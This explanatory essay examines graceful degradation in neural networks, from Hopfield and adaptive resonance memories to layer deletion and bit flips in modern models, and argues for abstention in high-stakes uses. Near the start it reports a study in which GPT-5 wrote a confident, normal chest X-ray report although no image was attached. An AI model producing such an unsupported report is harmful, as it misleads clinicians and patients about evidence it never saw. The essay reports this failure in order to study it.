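# Graceful degradation in neural networks and why it can be unsafe in high-stakes settings

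## What graceful degradation means

A system degrades gracefully when its performance declines gradually, rather than suddenly, as its parts fail or its input goes missing. Researchers have attributed this property to artificial neural networks since the 1980s. They have usually considered it a strength, because a network that loses a few of its parts or receives only some of the evidence still tends to produce an answer close to the right one. Problems arise when the right answer depends on the missing evidence.

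In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, an OpenAI model that accepts text and images, to interpret a chest X-ray without attaching one. GPT-5 returned a report in the standard radiology format, with findings on the heart and lungs, and concluded that there was no acute abnormality. The report gave no hint that the X-ray was missing. The researchers left the image out deliberately, but they point out that a failed upload has the same effect. They call such an answer a mirage. It is one kind of silent failure, meaning a wrong or unsupported output with no sign of a problem.

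### Units, weights and probabilities

A neural network consists of many simple computing elements, or units, joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that fixes how strongly one unit pushes another up or down. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* explains, a unit multiplies the activity of every unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection between them, adds up the products, and usually passes the sum through a simple function, for instance one that returns zero below some threshold:

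$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\, a_i\Big)$$

Here $a_j$ is the activity of the receiving unit, $a_i$ the activity of a sending unit, $w_{ij}$ the weight between them and $\phi$ the simple function. In the simplest design, activity passes from input units (for example, one for the brightness of each pixel) through hidden units to output units, one for each possible answer. Training presents examples to the network and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly until the outputs are close to the desired ones.

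The simplest way for a neural network to represent things is to give each one its own unit. In their 1986 chapter *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart call this a local representation. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in representing many items. For example, to represent the position of a dot on a sheet of paper, a local code divides the sheet into small squares and gives each square a unit. A distributed code covers the sheet with large overlapping circles, one unit to a circle. Any dot falls inside many circles, and the combination of active units shows where it is. If the local code loses a unit, the network can't detect dots in one square, whereas if the distributed code loses one, the network locates dots in that area slightly less exactly. This is the intuition behind most claims that neural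 networks degrade gracefully.

The output units of a classifier produce raw scores, which can be any numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{y_j}}$$

where $y_i$ is the score for class $i$ and $N$ the number of classes. Scores of 2, 1 and 0.1 for "pneumonia", "collapsed lung" and "normal" become probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. These always add up to 1 across the classes on the list. Unless a designer adds an entry for "none of these", the formula shares out the whole of the probability among the known answers, whatever the input was. Only the differences between scores matter, so a wide gap yields a probability near 1 regardless of what produced the gap. Language models apply the same function to choose each next fragment of text from a fixed vocabulary.

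A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own answer being correct. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 0.8 confidence are correct. Dymond (2021), in *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields*, a survey centred on computer vision, describes several measures of misplaced confidence. Expected calibration error is computed by grouping answers into bands by confidence and averaging the gaps between confidence and accuracy across the bands. The E99 error is the share of answers given with 99% confidence that are wrong, which should be about 1%. Because both measures are averages over a set of inputs, a model that scores well on one hospital's scans may be badly calibrated on another's, and a good score doesn't show whether any single answer is correct.

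That dependence on the collection matters most for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, those unlike anything in the data that trained the model.

### Three uses of one phrase

Writers use "graceful degradation" to mean several different things, sometimes in the same sentence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Noisy input or destruction of units causes graceful degradation of function". This covers two properties, tolerance of noisy input and tolerance of destroyed units, and a network can have one without the other.

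Engineers are concerned with destroyed units, broken connections and faulty chips. *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve, 2015) describes a system that keeps delivering acceptable, though possibly poorer, results, with accuracy falling in a controlled way as the faults get worse. *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation* (2025) describes the same idea for a small network running on microcontrollers, where each further failure lowers performance only a little more, and attributes this to distributed representation.

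Fault tolerance is stricter than graceful degradation, and Kulakov and colleagues reserve the term for operation to specification in spite of faults. *Towards Enhancing Fault Tolerance in Neural Networks* (2019) uses ε for the loss of performance that faults may cause. Complete fault tolerance means ε = 0, while graceful degradation allows a loss above zero but within a bound. This definition does not quite match the idea of a gradual decline, because a network could stay within its bound through ten failures and collapse at the eleventh. Kulakov and colleagues warn that performance may drop abruptly once faults pass a threshold. They use "robustness" for correct operation despite errors in the input, when the system itself is intact.

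Cognitive scientists have also used the phrase for imperfect input. In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, the opening chapter of the same 1986 work, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton use "Graceful degradation" as the heading for a passage about a toy memory of two street gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. Each gang member has a unit linked to units for properties such as his name, gang, age and occupation. Activating "Shark" and "in his 20s" sends activity to the unit for Ken, the only man who fits both, and from there to his name and other properties. The network still retrieves the best match when cues are incomplete or partly wrong. Errors are not fatal, according to the chapter, "unless they make the probe point to the wrong memory". This is a weaker requirement than robustness, because the answer doesn't have to stay correct as long as retrieval doesn't fail completely at the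 first bad cue.

The gang memory is a local code, with one unit for each person, so deleting Ken's unit removes the only connection between his name and his age. A network that copes well with bad input can therefore still cope badly with damage, and evidence for one kind of tolerance is not evidence for the other.

Machine-learning researchers have since also used the phrase to describe how models handle unfamiliar input. Dymond contrasts this with resilience to disruption in a system's architecture and defines it as optimising the drop in a model's performance as the data move further from the training distribution. On this account, the errors matter less than the high confidence with which the model makes them. Dymond imagines a drone surveying a coastline after a tsunami. If the scene is outside its training, its vision system might report low confidence and recommend that a person catalogue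 the area. It might give a coarser answer, such as "flooded" with no guess at the type of land underneath, or try to name vehicles that it knows only from descriptions. In other settings, engineers might retrain the model on the new data. This definition is broad because it includes attempts to answer as well as reports of low confidence.

In a narrower sense, a model degrades gracefully if it shifts towards a cautious fallback. *TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) blends a model's prediction with a user-specified fallback, and gives the fallback more weight as inputs become more unusual. Some networks seem to do something similar without being designed to. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports that predictions on unfamiliar inputs often approach the best single guess one could make without looking at the input.

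Tolerating imperfect input and retreating to a fallback can require opposite behaviour. Suppose a radiology model receives a scan whose lower third is black, and its training data held no such scans. Judged as a memory of the 1986 kind, the model does well if it uses what is visible, fills in the rest and names the disease it would have named from the whole scan. A retreat would count as lost accuracy. Judged by the fallback standard, it does well if its prediction moves away from any firm diagnosis and towards, for example, the share of each diagnosis in the training data. A firm diagnosis would count as overreach. The phrase "graceful degradation" doesn't settle which behaviour is right, because that depends on the patient. The model should answer if the upper lungs show the disease clearly, but not if the decisive shadow lay in the missing third.

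Not every fallback is cautious in its effects. Where most patients are healthy, reverting to the overall frequencies produces the answer "probably normal", which is uncomfortably close to what GPT-5 wrote about the X-ray that did not exist. A system can also fall back by stopping or by passing the case to a doctor, and the choice between these options depends on their consequences.

### Missing evidence and unfamiliar evidence

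In a partial input, some of the evidence the task needs is absent, masked or corrupted. An input can be partial, out-of-distribution (OOD), or both.

A half-erased 8 in ordinary handwriting is a partial but familiar input, because the network was trained on thousands of 8s. The remaining strokes may be enough to identify it, or they may look exactly like a 3. A sharp, well-lit photograph of a bird species absent from the training set is a complete but unfamiliar input. The softmax has no entry for that species, so it divides the probability among the species the network was trained on. A blurred scan from a new type of machine is both partial and unfamiliar, since some detail is missing and the remaining detail looks unlike the training scans.

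The boundary is not sharp, since a half-erased digit is itself a slightly unusual arrangement of pixels if the training set held only whole digits. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Dymond's survey separates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which arises when the training data do not adequately represent what the model now faces. The half-erased digit is closer to the aleatoric kind. More training will not recover the missing part of the digit, but a second copy of the page might. For the unknown bird, a better photograph would not help, but training on that species or asking a person who recognises it would.

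The X-ray that never arrived is the extreme case of partial input, with every pixel missing. It may also be unfamiliar to the model. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) claims that models that read images alongside text are never trained on cases where the image is missing, which would leave such a model with no examples of the right response.

### The argument in five steps

These definitions make it possible to state the case against relying on graceful degradation where errors are dangerous.

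1. Networks complete partial inputs. Hinton and colleagues describe how a fragment of a pattern activates some units, which act on others until the network produces the item that best fits the fragment. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* proposes something similar for absent images: the model fills in the picture that the question makes most likely and answers about that picture.

2. The output does not mark what was filled in. In a distributed memory, Hinton and colleagues write, there is "no sharp distinction between genuine memory and plausible reconstruction". Confidence could in principle supply the mark, so this step is open to measurement. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) compared two kinds of language model that both repair corrupted prompts, and found that the repair registered in the confidence of only one kind. *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability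 under Partial Observation* (2026) reports a starker mismatch in models of patient data: masking half of the time points more than tripled one model's error, while its estimate of its own uncertainty fell by more than half.

3. Unfamiliar inputs get the same treatment, often with high confidence. Dymond makes this the central problem of the field. The drift that Kang and colleagues observed pulls the other way.

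4. Where stakes are high, an unmarked error can cost more than no answer. "No image received" costs a second upload. A false "no abnormality" may send a patient home, and Asadi and colleagues warn that in a chain of automated programs the invented finding could pass into later reports and clinical decisions.

5. So the system needs a way to abstain, that is, to decline to answer, whether by a plain "I don't know" or by referring the case to a person or another system.

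The claims about completion, marking and unfamiliar inputs are factual, and each could hold for one kind of network and fail for another. The claim about stakes depends on the consequences, which differ between a hospital and a holiday photo album. The conclusion also requires a signal that separates the inputs a system should decline from those it should answer, and the premises do not supply one. Without that signal, a system can only refuse more or less blindly. Every false abstention, a refusal on an input the system could have answered correctly, then gives up some of the tolerance that made neural networks attractive. An ordinary program can detect a lost upload by checking whether a file is attached, but that check will not catch a scan with a smudge over the one spot that matters.

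## How a distributed memory completes a partial input

The claim that neural networks complete partial inputs began as a claim about memory. A conventional computer stores each record at an address, and a program needs that address to retrieve the record. People can instead recall something from part of its content, even when some of the details they are given are wrong. Hinton and colleagues give the example of an actor who is intelligent and a politician, and many people can quickly name someone who fits. Computer scientists call this kind of memory content-addressable.

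An ordinary program can also complete a partial input by using an index, which lists the records that have each property. McClelland and colleagues accept that this works when the query contains no errors. A single wrong property can make the lookup fail, because the right record is missing from that property's list, and the program then has to try many combinations of properties to recover. They claim that their network needs "no special error-recovery scheme", since the process that answers good queries also handles bad ones. This is a real advantage, but an index also has one. When no record fits, the lookup returns nothing, so the user can see that something is wrong with the query.

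### The Jets and the Sharks

The gang memory tolerates a partly wrong query because its units compete. Units for incompatible properties, such as "single" and "married", inhibit one another, as do the units for different men, so the unit for the man who best matches the query suppresses the others. Each man's unit also has two-way connections with the units for his properties, so activity can spread from those units to the units for other men who share the properties.

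This circulation of activity can supply facts that the memory does not hold. McClelland and colleagues simulated a network that had no occupation stored for a Jet called Lance. His other properties partly activated several Jets who resembled him. All of them were burglars, so the network filled in "burglar" for Lance. McClelland and colleagues call this default assignment. Lance was in fact a burglar in the original list, but they concede that a default may be wrong. It rests on the rule of thumb that things alike in known respects are probably alike in others. The network has no unit to mark a filled-in property as a guess.

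Vague queries produce a related effect. Activating "Jet" alone brings up "single", "in his 20s" and "junior high school education", because nine of the 15 Jets have each of these properties, but no individual Jet has all three. The network handles occupation better. The Jets are evenly divided among three occupations, so all three occupation units become partly active and none dominates. Anyone who looked at those units could see that the query did not determine an occupation.

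Such ties are easily broken, though. Four men are in their 20s with a junior high school education, and two of them are married and two divorced. When the researchers probed for that combination, "married" came out slightly ahead because of extra activity from Al, a married burglar who did not quite match the query. A program that reported only the most active unit would have output "married" because of a man outside the group.

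McClelland and colleagues call the gang memory a stepping stone towards models with more distributed representations, in which no single unit stands for Lance. Hinton and colleagues describe such a memory as a large set of small, plausible inferences. Each unit stands for a minor feature, and each connection for an inference from one feature to another. A pattern of activity is stable if it violates these inferences less than any neighbouring pattern does. A genuine memory is stable because the weights changed when that pattern occurred, whereas what Hinton and colleagues call a confabulation is stable because of weight changes that stored several other patterns. The retrieved pattern contains no record of which weight changes made it stable.

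### Smudged letters and missing sounds

McClelland and Rumelhart had already built a model of reading that completes words. It has detectors for strokes, letters and four-letter words. Suppose W, O and R are visible and a blot covers part of the last letter, leaving strokes that fit either K or R. At first the detectors for K and R in that position become active together. The active letter detectors excite the detectors for words that contain those letters, but only WORK matches an active letter in all four positions. The WORK detector suppresses the other word detectors and sends activity back to the detectors for its own letters, which puts K ahead of R in the last position. K then suppresses R completely, although R fitted the visible strokes just as well.

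The model can also complete strings that are not words. McClelland and colleagues describe a display of YEAD in which the second letter is partly hidden and could be either E or F. The string partly activates YEAR, BEAD, DEAD, HEAD and READ. No single word dominates, but together they support E, and no similar word supports F. The model therefore identifies the second letter of an unfamiliar string correctly by using familiar words. If the string had been YFAD, perhaps part of a serial number, the same strokes would have been visible and the model would still have settled on E.

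People do something similar with speech. The chapter cites a 1970 experiment in which Warren played listeners the word "legislature" with the "s" replaced by a click. They identified the word and heard the missing "s" as if it had been there. This phonemic restoration effect is nearly always useful in conversation, because a cough that hides an "s" does not change what the speaker said. But the listeners also had great difficulty saying where in the word the click had come, which shows that a person can lose track of where a gap was even when a separate noise marks it.

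### Hopfield's network

Hinton and colleagues admit that it is easy to imagine a network settling on the item that best fits a description and harder to make it happen. A simple network for which one can prove that it settles had appeared four years earlier. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, used units that are either on (1) or off (0), with a connection between every pair. To store a set of patterns, he gave each connection the weight

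$$T_{ij} = \sum_s (2V_i^s - 1)(2V_j^s - 1), \qquad T_{ii} = 0$$

where $V_i^s$ is the value of unit $i$ in pattern $s$. Each pattern in which two units have the same value adds 1 to the weight between them, and each pattern in which they differ subtracts 1. Retrieval begins with the units set to the probe. Each unit then recalculates at random moments. It adds up its weighted input from the other units and switches on if the total is above a threshold, usually zero, or off if it is below.

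Hopfield showed that this process stops by defining a quantity called the energy:

$$E = -\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i \neq j} T_{ij} V_i V_j$$

When one unit changes by $\Delta V_i$, the energy changes by

$$\Delta E = -\Delta V_i \sum_{j \neq i} T_{ij} V_j$$

The sum on the right is the unit's total input. A unit switches on only when that total is positive and off only when it is negative, so the product of the change in its state and its total input is positive, and every change lowers the energy. The network has a finite number of states, so it must eventually reach one where no single change can lower the energy further. The states that lead to a given end state form its basin of attraction.

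If the end states are the stored patterns, the network is a content-addressable memory, and any partial input that falls in a pattern's basin retrieves the whole pattern. In simulations with 30 units and five random patterns, Hopfield changed some of the units in a stored pattern and let the network run. With up to five units changed, the network reached the nearest memory more than 90% of the time. The rate then fell smoothly to about 20% at 12 changes, twice the level of chance.

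Hopfield also started the network from random states. About 85% of these runs ended in one of the assigned memories (or its mirror image, with every unit reversed, which is always stable too). Another 5% ended very close to one, and 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning, which researchers now call spurious states. A random starting state is not a damaged copy of any memory, so the 85% should not be read as a success rate. In most of these runs, the network turned noise into a specific memory. Hopfield wrote that, with a threshold of zero, the network behaves as a "forced categorizer".

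Hopfield found that if a new pattern specifies only some of the units, the same network sets the others by default, according to the average correlations among the stored patterns. Similar memories can also merge. In a network of 100 units, two patterns that differed in only ten units often merged into a single stable state, which is a problem if the memory has to distinguish a rare disease from a common one.

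Some earlier associative networks were linear, so their output was a weighted sum of their inputs. Hopfield noted that such a network, given a mixture of 60% of one stimulus and 40% of another, returns the two responses mixed in the same proportions. He called that output generally meaningless and considered it an improvement that his own network would probably return the first response in full. He was probably right for a memory, but the mixed output preserved the useful fact that the input was a mixture.

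### An example with eight units

A network small enough to check by hand shows what completion discards. It uses the values +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, a variant that Hopfield also discusses, and 0 in a probe marks a missing value. The two stored patterns are

$$p^1 = (+,+,+,+,-,-,-,-), \qquad p^2 = (+,-,+,-,+,-,+,-)$$

and the weights are

$$W_{ij} = \frac{p^1_i p^1_j + p^2_i p^2_j}{8}, \qquad W_{ii} = 0$$

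The weight between two units is 0.25 if they agree in both patterns, −0.25 if they disagree in both, and 0 otherwise. For example, unit 1 has a weight of 0.25 to unit 3, −0.25 to units 6 and 8, and 0 to the rest.

One probe is the first half of $p^1$ with the second half missing. The other is a complete vector, $q = (-,-,+,+,-,-,-,-)$, which matches $p^1$ in six places and $p^2$ in four. The table lists each unit's total input from the other units and the energy before and after the update.

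| | First half of $p^1$ | Complete vector $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | + + + + 0 0 0 0 | − − + + − − − − |
| Input to units 1 and 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Input to units 3 and 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Input to units 5 to 8 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| State after one update | + + + + − − − − | + + + + − − − − |
| Energy before | −0.5 | 0 |
| Energy after | −3 | −3 |

Each unit takes the sign of its total input, so both probes return $p^1$ after a single update. For the half probe, this is standard pattern completion. For $q$, the update corrects an error if $q$ was a copy of $p^1$ with two corrupted units, but if $q$ was a new item that happened to resemble $p^1$, the update replaces it with $p^1$. Nothing in the network distinguishes these two cases, because the input, the weights and the result are identical in both.

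The network's only stable states are $p^1$, $p^2$ and their mirror images, so each of the 256 possible complete inputs ends in one of those four if the units update one at a time. Nobody stored the mirror images, but the network can still return them. For example, setting the last four units to + and leaving the others blank returns the mirror image (−, −, −, −, +, +, +, +). Its energy is −3, the same as that of a stored pattern.

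A fragment that matches two stored patterns equally well can't determine which one the network recalls. Suppose the probe fixes only units 1 and 3, both at +, where the two patterns agree. The patterns also agree on units 6 and 8, which each receive an input of −0.5, and the network completes them correctly. The patterns differ on the other four units, whose total input is exactly zero. This zero accurately reflects that the probe favours neither pattern, but each unit must still be either + or −, so in practice arbitrary starting values decide which memory appears. Hopfield describes the behaviour of his full-sized networks similarly, as a statistical choice between the memories that the probe most resembles.

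### Energy as a sign of familiarity

Only the starting energy in the example gives information about the probes, because the final energy is −3 for both. For complete inputs, the starting energy ranges from +1 for a vector unrelated to either pattern to −3 for a stored pattern, and $q$ is much closer to the unfamiliar end. The half probe needs a different scale because an input with fewer active units has fewer pairs that contribute energy. Its starting energy of −0.5 is the lowest possible for any probe restricted to those four units, so it is as familiar as a fragment of that size can be.

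A designer could therefore measure the energy of each complete probe before retrieval and refuse those above, say, −1.25. A copy of $p^1$ with one wrong unit has an energy of −1.5 and would pass. The network would refuse $q$, which is right if $q$ was a new item. If $q$ was a damaged $p^1$, this would be a false abstention, since the network would have repaired it. The energy measures how far a probe lies from the stored patterns but can't show whether the probe is damaged or new, so the cut-off has to depend on whether it is worse to refuse a damaged pattern or to accept a new item.

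In the original paper, Hopfield described how changing one parameter, the threshold, could remove the forced choice and let the network refuse an unfamiliar probe. With his on/off units, the state in which every unit is off is always stable, but the network rarely reaches it when the threshold is zero. Raising the threshold for all units makes the network likely to settle into that state when a probe does not resemble a stored pattern closely enough. Hopfield described this result as "positive recognition that the starting state is not familiar".

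Hopfield also found that a network's response can still show whether a pattern is familiar after the network can no longer recall it. A network of this kind can recall about 0.15 patterns per unit, or 15 patterns for 100 units, before errors become severe. When Hopfield stored 500 patterns in 100 units, none of them was stable. Yet he could still distinguish stored patterns from new ones most of the time by how quickly units began to change, because new patterns caused more changes at the start.

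Bogacz, Brown and Giraud-Carrier (1999), in *High capacity neural networks for familiarity discrimination*, turned this into a purpose. One of their two models checks the energy of a Hopfield network and gives up retrieving patterns altogether. A short calculation shows why this is a good trade. With $N$ units and $P$ random patterns, and weights scaled as in the example, the energy of a complete probe is

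$$E = -\frac{1}{2}\left(\sum_{\mu=1}^{P} \frac{m_\mu^2}{N} - P\right)$$

where $m_\mu$ is the number of units on which the probe matches pattern $\mu$ minus the number on which it does not. For an unrelated probe, each squared term averages 1, so the sum roughly cancels $P$ and the energy falls near zero, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{P/2}$. For a stored probe, one of the matches is perfect, which lowers the energy by about $N/2$. With 100 units and 500 patterns the gap is 50 and the standard deviation about 16, so a cut-off halfway between would misjudge about 6% of each kind. The number of patterns that the energy can separate from new ones grows roughly with the square of the number of units, whereas the number that the network can recall grows only in proportion to it.

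In *A Familiarity Discrimination Algorithm Inspired by Computations of the Perirhinal Cortex*, the same three researchers present the energy method as a model of a brain area involved in recognising things as familiar. Researchers continue to study this kind of recognition, partly because people are so good at it. Li, Tang and Bogacz (2025) cite a 1973 experiment in which people recognised stimuli they had seen before with 83% accuracy.

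A system that examines only the finished answer misses the familiarity signal, because the signal fades early. *Dynamics and robustness of familiarity memory* (2007) compared the energy and its rate of change over time as signals of familiarity and found that both decay very quickly after the network receives a stimulus. The same thing happens in the eight-unit example, where one update brings both probes to −3.

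### Testing the match before accepting it

Gail Carpenter and Stephen Grossberg designed adaptive resonance theory (ART), a family of networks that check a retrieved category against the input. They presented it in *Adaptive Resonance Theory* (1986) and explain the procedure in a handbook article of the same name (1993). An input activates a set of features, and the category that receives the most support from them becomes a hypothesis. The network then sends that category's prototype, the set of features learned for that category, back to the feature level and compares it with the input.

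A parameter called vigilance sets how close the match has to be. In the simplest version, which uses features that are either present or absent, the network accepts the category if

$$\frac{\text{features shared by the input and the prototype}}{\text{features in the input}} \geq \rho$$

where $\rho$ is the vigilance. Suppose an input has ten features and the prototype contains seven of them. The match is 0.7, which passes at a vigilance of 0.6 and fails at 0.8. If it fails, the network shuts off the category and searches for a better one. Low vigilance gives broad categories such as "dog", while high vigilance can separate individual dogs. In the supervised version, ARTMAP, a wrong prediction raises the vigilance just enough to start a new search.

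This comes close to a mechanism for abstention, but when every known category fails, the network assigns the input to an unused unit and starts to learn a new category instead of declining to answer. That is sensible while the network is still learning. If a hospital uses the network to make diagnoses, however, the new category has no diagnosis attached, and an engineer would have to add a rule that passes such cases to a doctor.

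The formula also cannot detect missing features, because its denominator counts only the features in the input. A fragment with four features, all of which belong to the prototype, scores 4/4 and passes at any vigilance. In this simple form, the test guards against unfamiliar inputs, which contain features the category does not predict, far better than against partial ones.

### Waiting for the answer to settle

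A Hopfield network with symmetric weights always settles if its units update one at a time, so settling gives no information about the probe. Pentti Kanerva's sparse distributed memory, developed in the 1980s, differs in this respect. Its data and addresses are long strings of bits, and its storage locations are scattered thinly among the possible addresses. *A View of Kanerva's Sparse Distributed Memory* (Denning, 1986) explains that writing a string at an address stores it in every location within a fixed distance $D$ of that address, measured as the number of differing bits. Each location keeps a counter for every bit, which goes up for a 1 and down for a 0. To read from an address, the memory adds up the counters of all the locations in range and takes a majority vote on each bit.

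The output of one reading can serve as the address for the next. In *Sparse Distributed Memory and Related Models*, Kanerva (1992) stored nine noisy versions of a circle, each a string of 256 bits with 20% noise, and used a tenth noisy version as the address. The first reading produced a much cleaner circle than any of the noisy versions. Using that circle as the next address produced a nearly noise-free one, which retrieved itself when used as an address. This final circle was the common prototype of the nine stored versions and had not itself been stored.

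Repeated reading works only if the probe starts within a critical distance of a stored pattern. Denning puts this distance at about $D/2$ when the memory is lightly loaded, and it shrinks to zero as the memory fills up. For strings of 1,000 bits he lists values of $D$ around 450, so up to about 225 bits could be wrong. Beyond the critical distance, successive readings may not converge on any stored pattern. *Sparse Distributed Memory*, a set of lecture slides on the model, suggests that fast convergence may correspond to "knowing that one knows", and that the tip-of-the-tongue feeling may occur near the critical distance.

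The slides present this as an interpretation of human experience, not as a tested rule for refusing queries. Such a rule would work only partly, because a new item within the critical distance of an old one would converge quickly and look well known, as $q$ does in the eight-unit network. According to *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021), one value of $D$ maximises the number of patterns the memory can store, and another maximises the noise a query can contain and still reach the right pattern. A designer who chooses the second value widens the range of damaged queries that the memory repairs, but also the range of new items that it replaces with old ones.

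### Networks without feedback

Most classifiers in use today are feedforward, so activity passes from input to output once and does not circulate. This limits what we can conclude about them from the memory models. Hopfield contrasted his network with the perceptrons of the 1950s and 1960s, whose connections ran mainly forward, and attributed all his interesting results to strong feedback. A feedforward classifier does not settle into a stable state, so it has no basins of attraction in his sense and no energy that falls as it runs. It also does not have to reconstruct its input, and can go from half of an 8 to the label "8" without representing the missing half.

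The forced choice does carry over, because a softmax without an entry for "none of these" divides all possible inputs among the known classes, much as the eight-unit network divides its 256 inputs among four end states. Similar inputs also tend to produce similar outputs. McClelland and colleagues illustrate this with a pattern associator, a simple feedforward network that links the sight of a rose, coded as +1 or −1 on four units, to its smell, coded on another four. Every weight is 0.25 or −0.25. The complete sight pattern produces the smell pattern at full strength. If one of the four inputs is missing, every output keeps the right sign but its size drops to 0.75. If one input is reversed, the size drops to 0.5.

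Here the network tolerates the missing input, but its output is weaker as a result. If a softmax followed, the confidence would fall too. With two classes whose scores differ by 4, the leading class has a probability of 0.98. Reducing the difference to 3 lowers this to 0.95, and reducing it to 2 lowers it to 0.88. So a network can complete a partial input without hiding that part of it was missing. Hopfield's network hides this because it repeatedly forces each unit to one of two values. Modern feedforward networks have many layers of non-linear units between input and output, and neither model determines how much of the weakening would remain after those layers.

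Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are more closely related to these memories. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* argues that attention, which lets a transformer draw information from other parts of its input, approximates a reading from Kanerva's memory. But a transformer makes a fixed number of these readings, set by its number of layers, rather than repeating them until the result stops changing. A language model does feed each new word back in as input, but this lengthens the text and does not clean up the original query. A transformer therefore has no settling time to measure, and modern scores of unfamiliarity have to use other quantities, such as the network's raw outputs. The memory models make it plausible that a vision-language model asked about a missing picture would answer from whatever picture the question suggests, but only experiments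 on such models can show whether they do.

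## Damage inside the network

The memory examples involved a faulty probe and an intact network. Engineers worry about the reverse, a good input reaching a damaged network.

The eight-unit memory can tolerate some damage of this kind. When it completes $p^1$ from the first half, each missing unit receives an input of −0.5 through two connections that carry −0.25 each. If one connection breaks, the input halves but keeps its sign, so the network still returns $p^1$. If both break, the unit receives no input on the first update, but a third connection, from another restored unit, sets it correctly on the second.

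### Many small contributions or one large one

Suppose a network chooses between two classes by adding up 100 contributions. Seventy are +0.1 and favour the right class, and thirty are −0.1 and favour the wrong one:

$$s = 70(0.1) + 30(-0.1) = 4$$

The difference between the two classes' scores, $s$, is 4 before any damage, which gives a confidence of 0.98, the same as for the intact pattern associator. Losing one favourable contribution lowers $s$ to 3.9, which hardly matters. Losing a random half of all the contributions leaves $s$ at about 2, with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the confidence falls to about 0.88 but the answer almost never changes, as in textbook examples of graceful degradation.

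Now suppose that one contribution is +5 and the other 99 add up to −1. The total is still 4, so the intact network gives the same answer with the same confidence. Deleting any one of the 99 small contributions changes little, but deleting the large one leaves −1, and the network switches to the wrong class. An engineer who tested this network by deleting one contribution at random would have a 99% chance of missing the problem.

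Both sums cover only damage that removes a contribution. A fault can also replace a weight with a wrong number, and a large enough number will dominate the total no matter how evenly contributions were spread across the network.

### Tolerance that depends on training

Early experiments on small networks gave mixed results on whether networks tolerate damage. Kulakov and colleagues recount that Mozer removed units without harming performance, and that Tai found Hopfield's model could tolerate losses of up to 40%. But Carter and Segee found that networks do not always tolerate the loss of processing elements. Segee and colleagues traced the differences to the training algorithm and the network's initial state, and Nijhuis and colleagues concluded that designers have to use a suitable training scheme to make networks fault tolerant.

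Ordinary training adjusts the weights until the output is right, whether that output depends on 100 contributions or mostly on one. According to Kulakov and colleagues, faults during training help by spreading information more evenly among the weights. Otherwise, some connections can become very influential while others are almost useless. The researchers also warn that engineers can't predict the combined effect of several faults by adding up their separate effects, because the faults interact.

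### Removing layers from language models

Current language models have a structural reason to tolerate some damage. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total instead of replacing it:

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + f_\ell(x_\ell)$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the total that reaches layer $\ell$, and $f_\ell$ is what the layer computes from it. A residual connection is the path that carries $x_\ell$ past the layer. Deleting a layer removes one term from the total, much as in the first sum, but it also slightly alters the input to later layers.

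Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, then tested them on a million fragments of text. Without retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy. Changes to the middle layers did the least damage, while losing the first layer was catastrophic. Lad and colleagues suspect that residual connections let training build many short paths that act as an ensemble. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) cites a 2016 experiment that supports this. Veit and colleagues found that image networks with residual connections survived the deletion of layers, while convolutional networks without them did not. Both kinds use distributed representations, so distributed representations alone can't explain the tolerance.

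GPT-2 also withstood damage better than Pythia. Lad and colleagues think this is partly because GPT-2's developers used dropout, which switches off random units during training. That explanation would fit the earlier findings. They also note that a GPT-2 layer has fewer parameters, so deleting a layer does less damage.

Work on newer models shows that the damage depends heavily on which layer is removed. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, removed layers from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers, and measured perplexity, which reflects how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of text (lower is better). Removing one layer raised perplexity by 2.5% or 9.6%, depending on the method used to choose it. With three layers removed, the same two methods gave increases of 10.2% and 24.3%.

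Larger models are not necessarily safer. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) damaged attention heads, the parts of a layer that fetch information from earlier text, and measured how much the rest of the network made up for the loss. It damaged enough heads in each model to remove about the same amount from the output score. In both model families, more of that loss reached the output in the larger models. Lad and colleagues found that models with more layers were more robust, but one layer is a smaller share of a deeper model, so the two results are compatible.

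### One flipped bit

A computer typically stores a 32-bit weight as a sign, a string of digits and an exponent that sets its scale. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of 0.15625, which is $1.25 \times 2^{-3}$. Flipping one of the less significant digits changes it to 0.15625828, but flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes it to $1.25 \times 2^{125}$, or about $5 \times 10^{37}$.

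Hong and colleagues tested 19 image classifiers. In the eight smallest, they flipped every bit of every weight, one at a time, and measured accuracy after each flip. In the larger ones, they tested samples. They counted a weight as vulnerable if flipping one of its bits could reduce the model's accuracy by more than a tenth. In most of the models, between 40% and 51% of the weights were vulnerable, and most models had at least one weight where a single flip reduced accuracy by over 90%. In the five models for which they compared directions, only flips from 0 to 1 did serious damage, because a flip from 1 to 0 can't greatly increase a weight's size. Dropout did little to help, so training a network to tolerate lost units does not necessarily protect it against corrupted weights.

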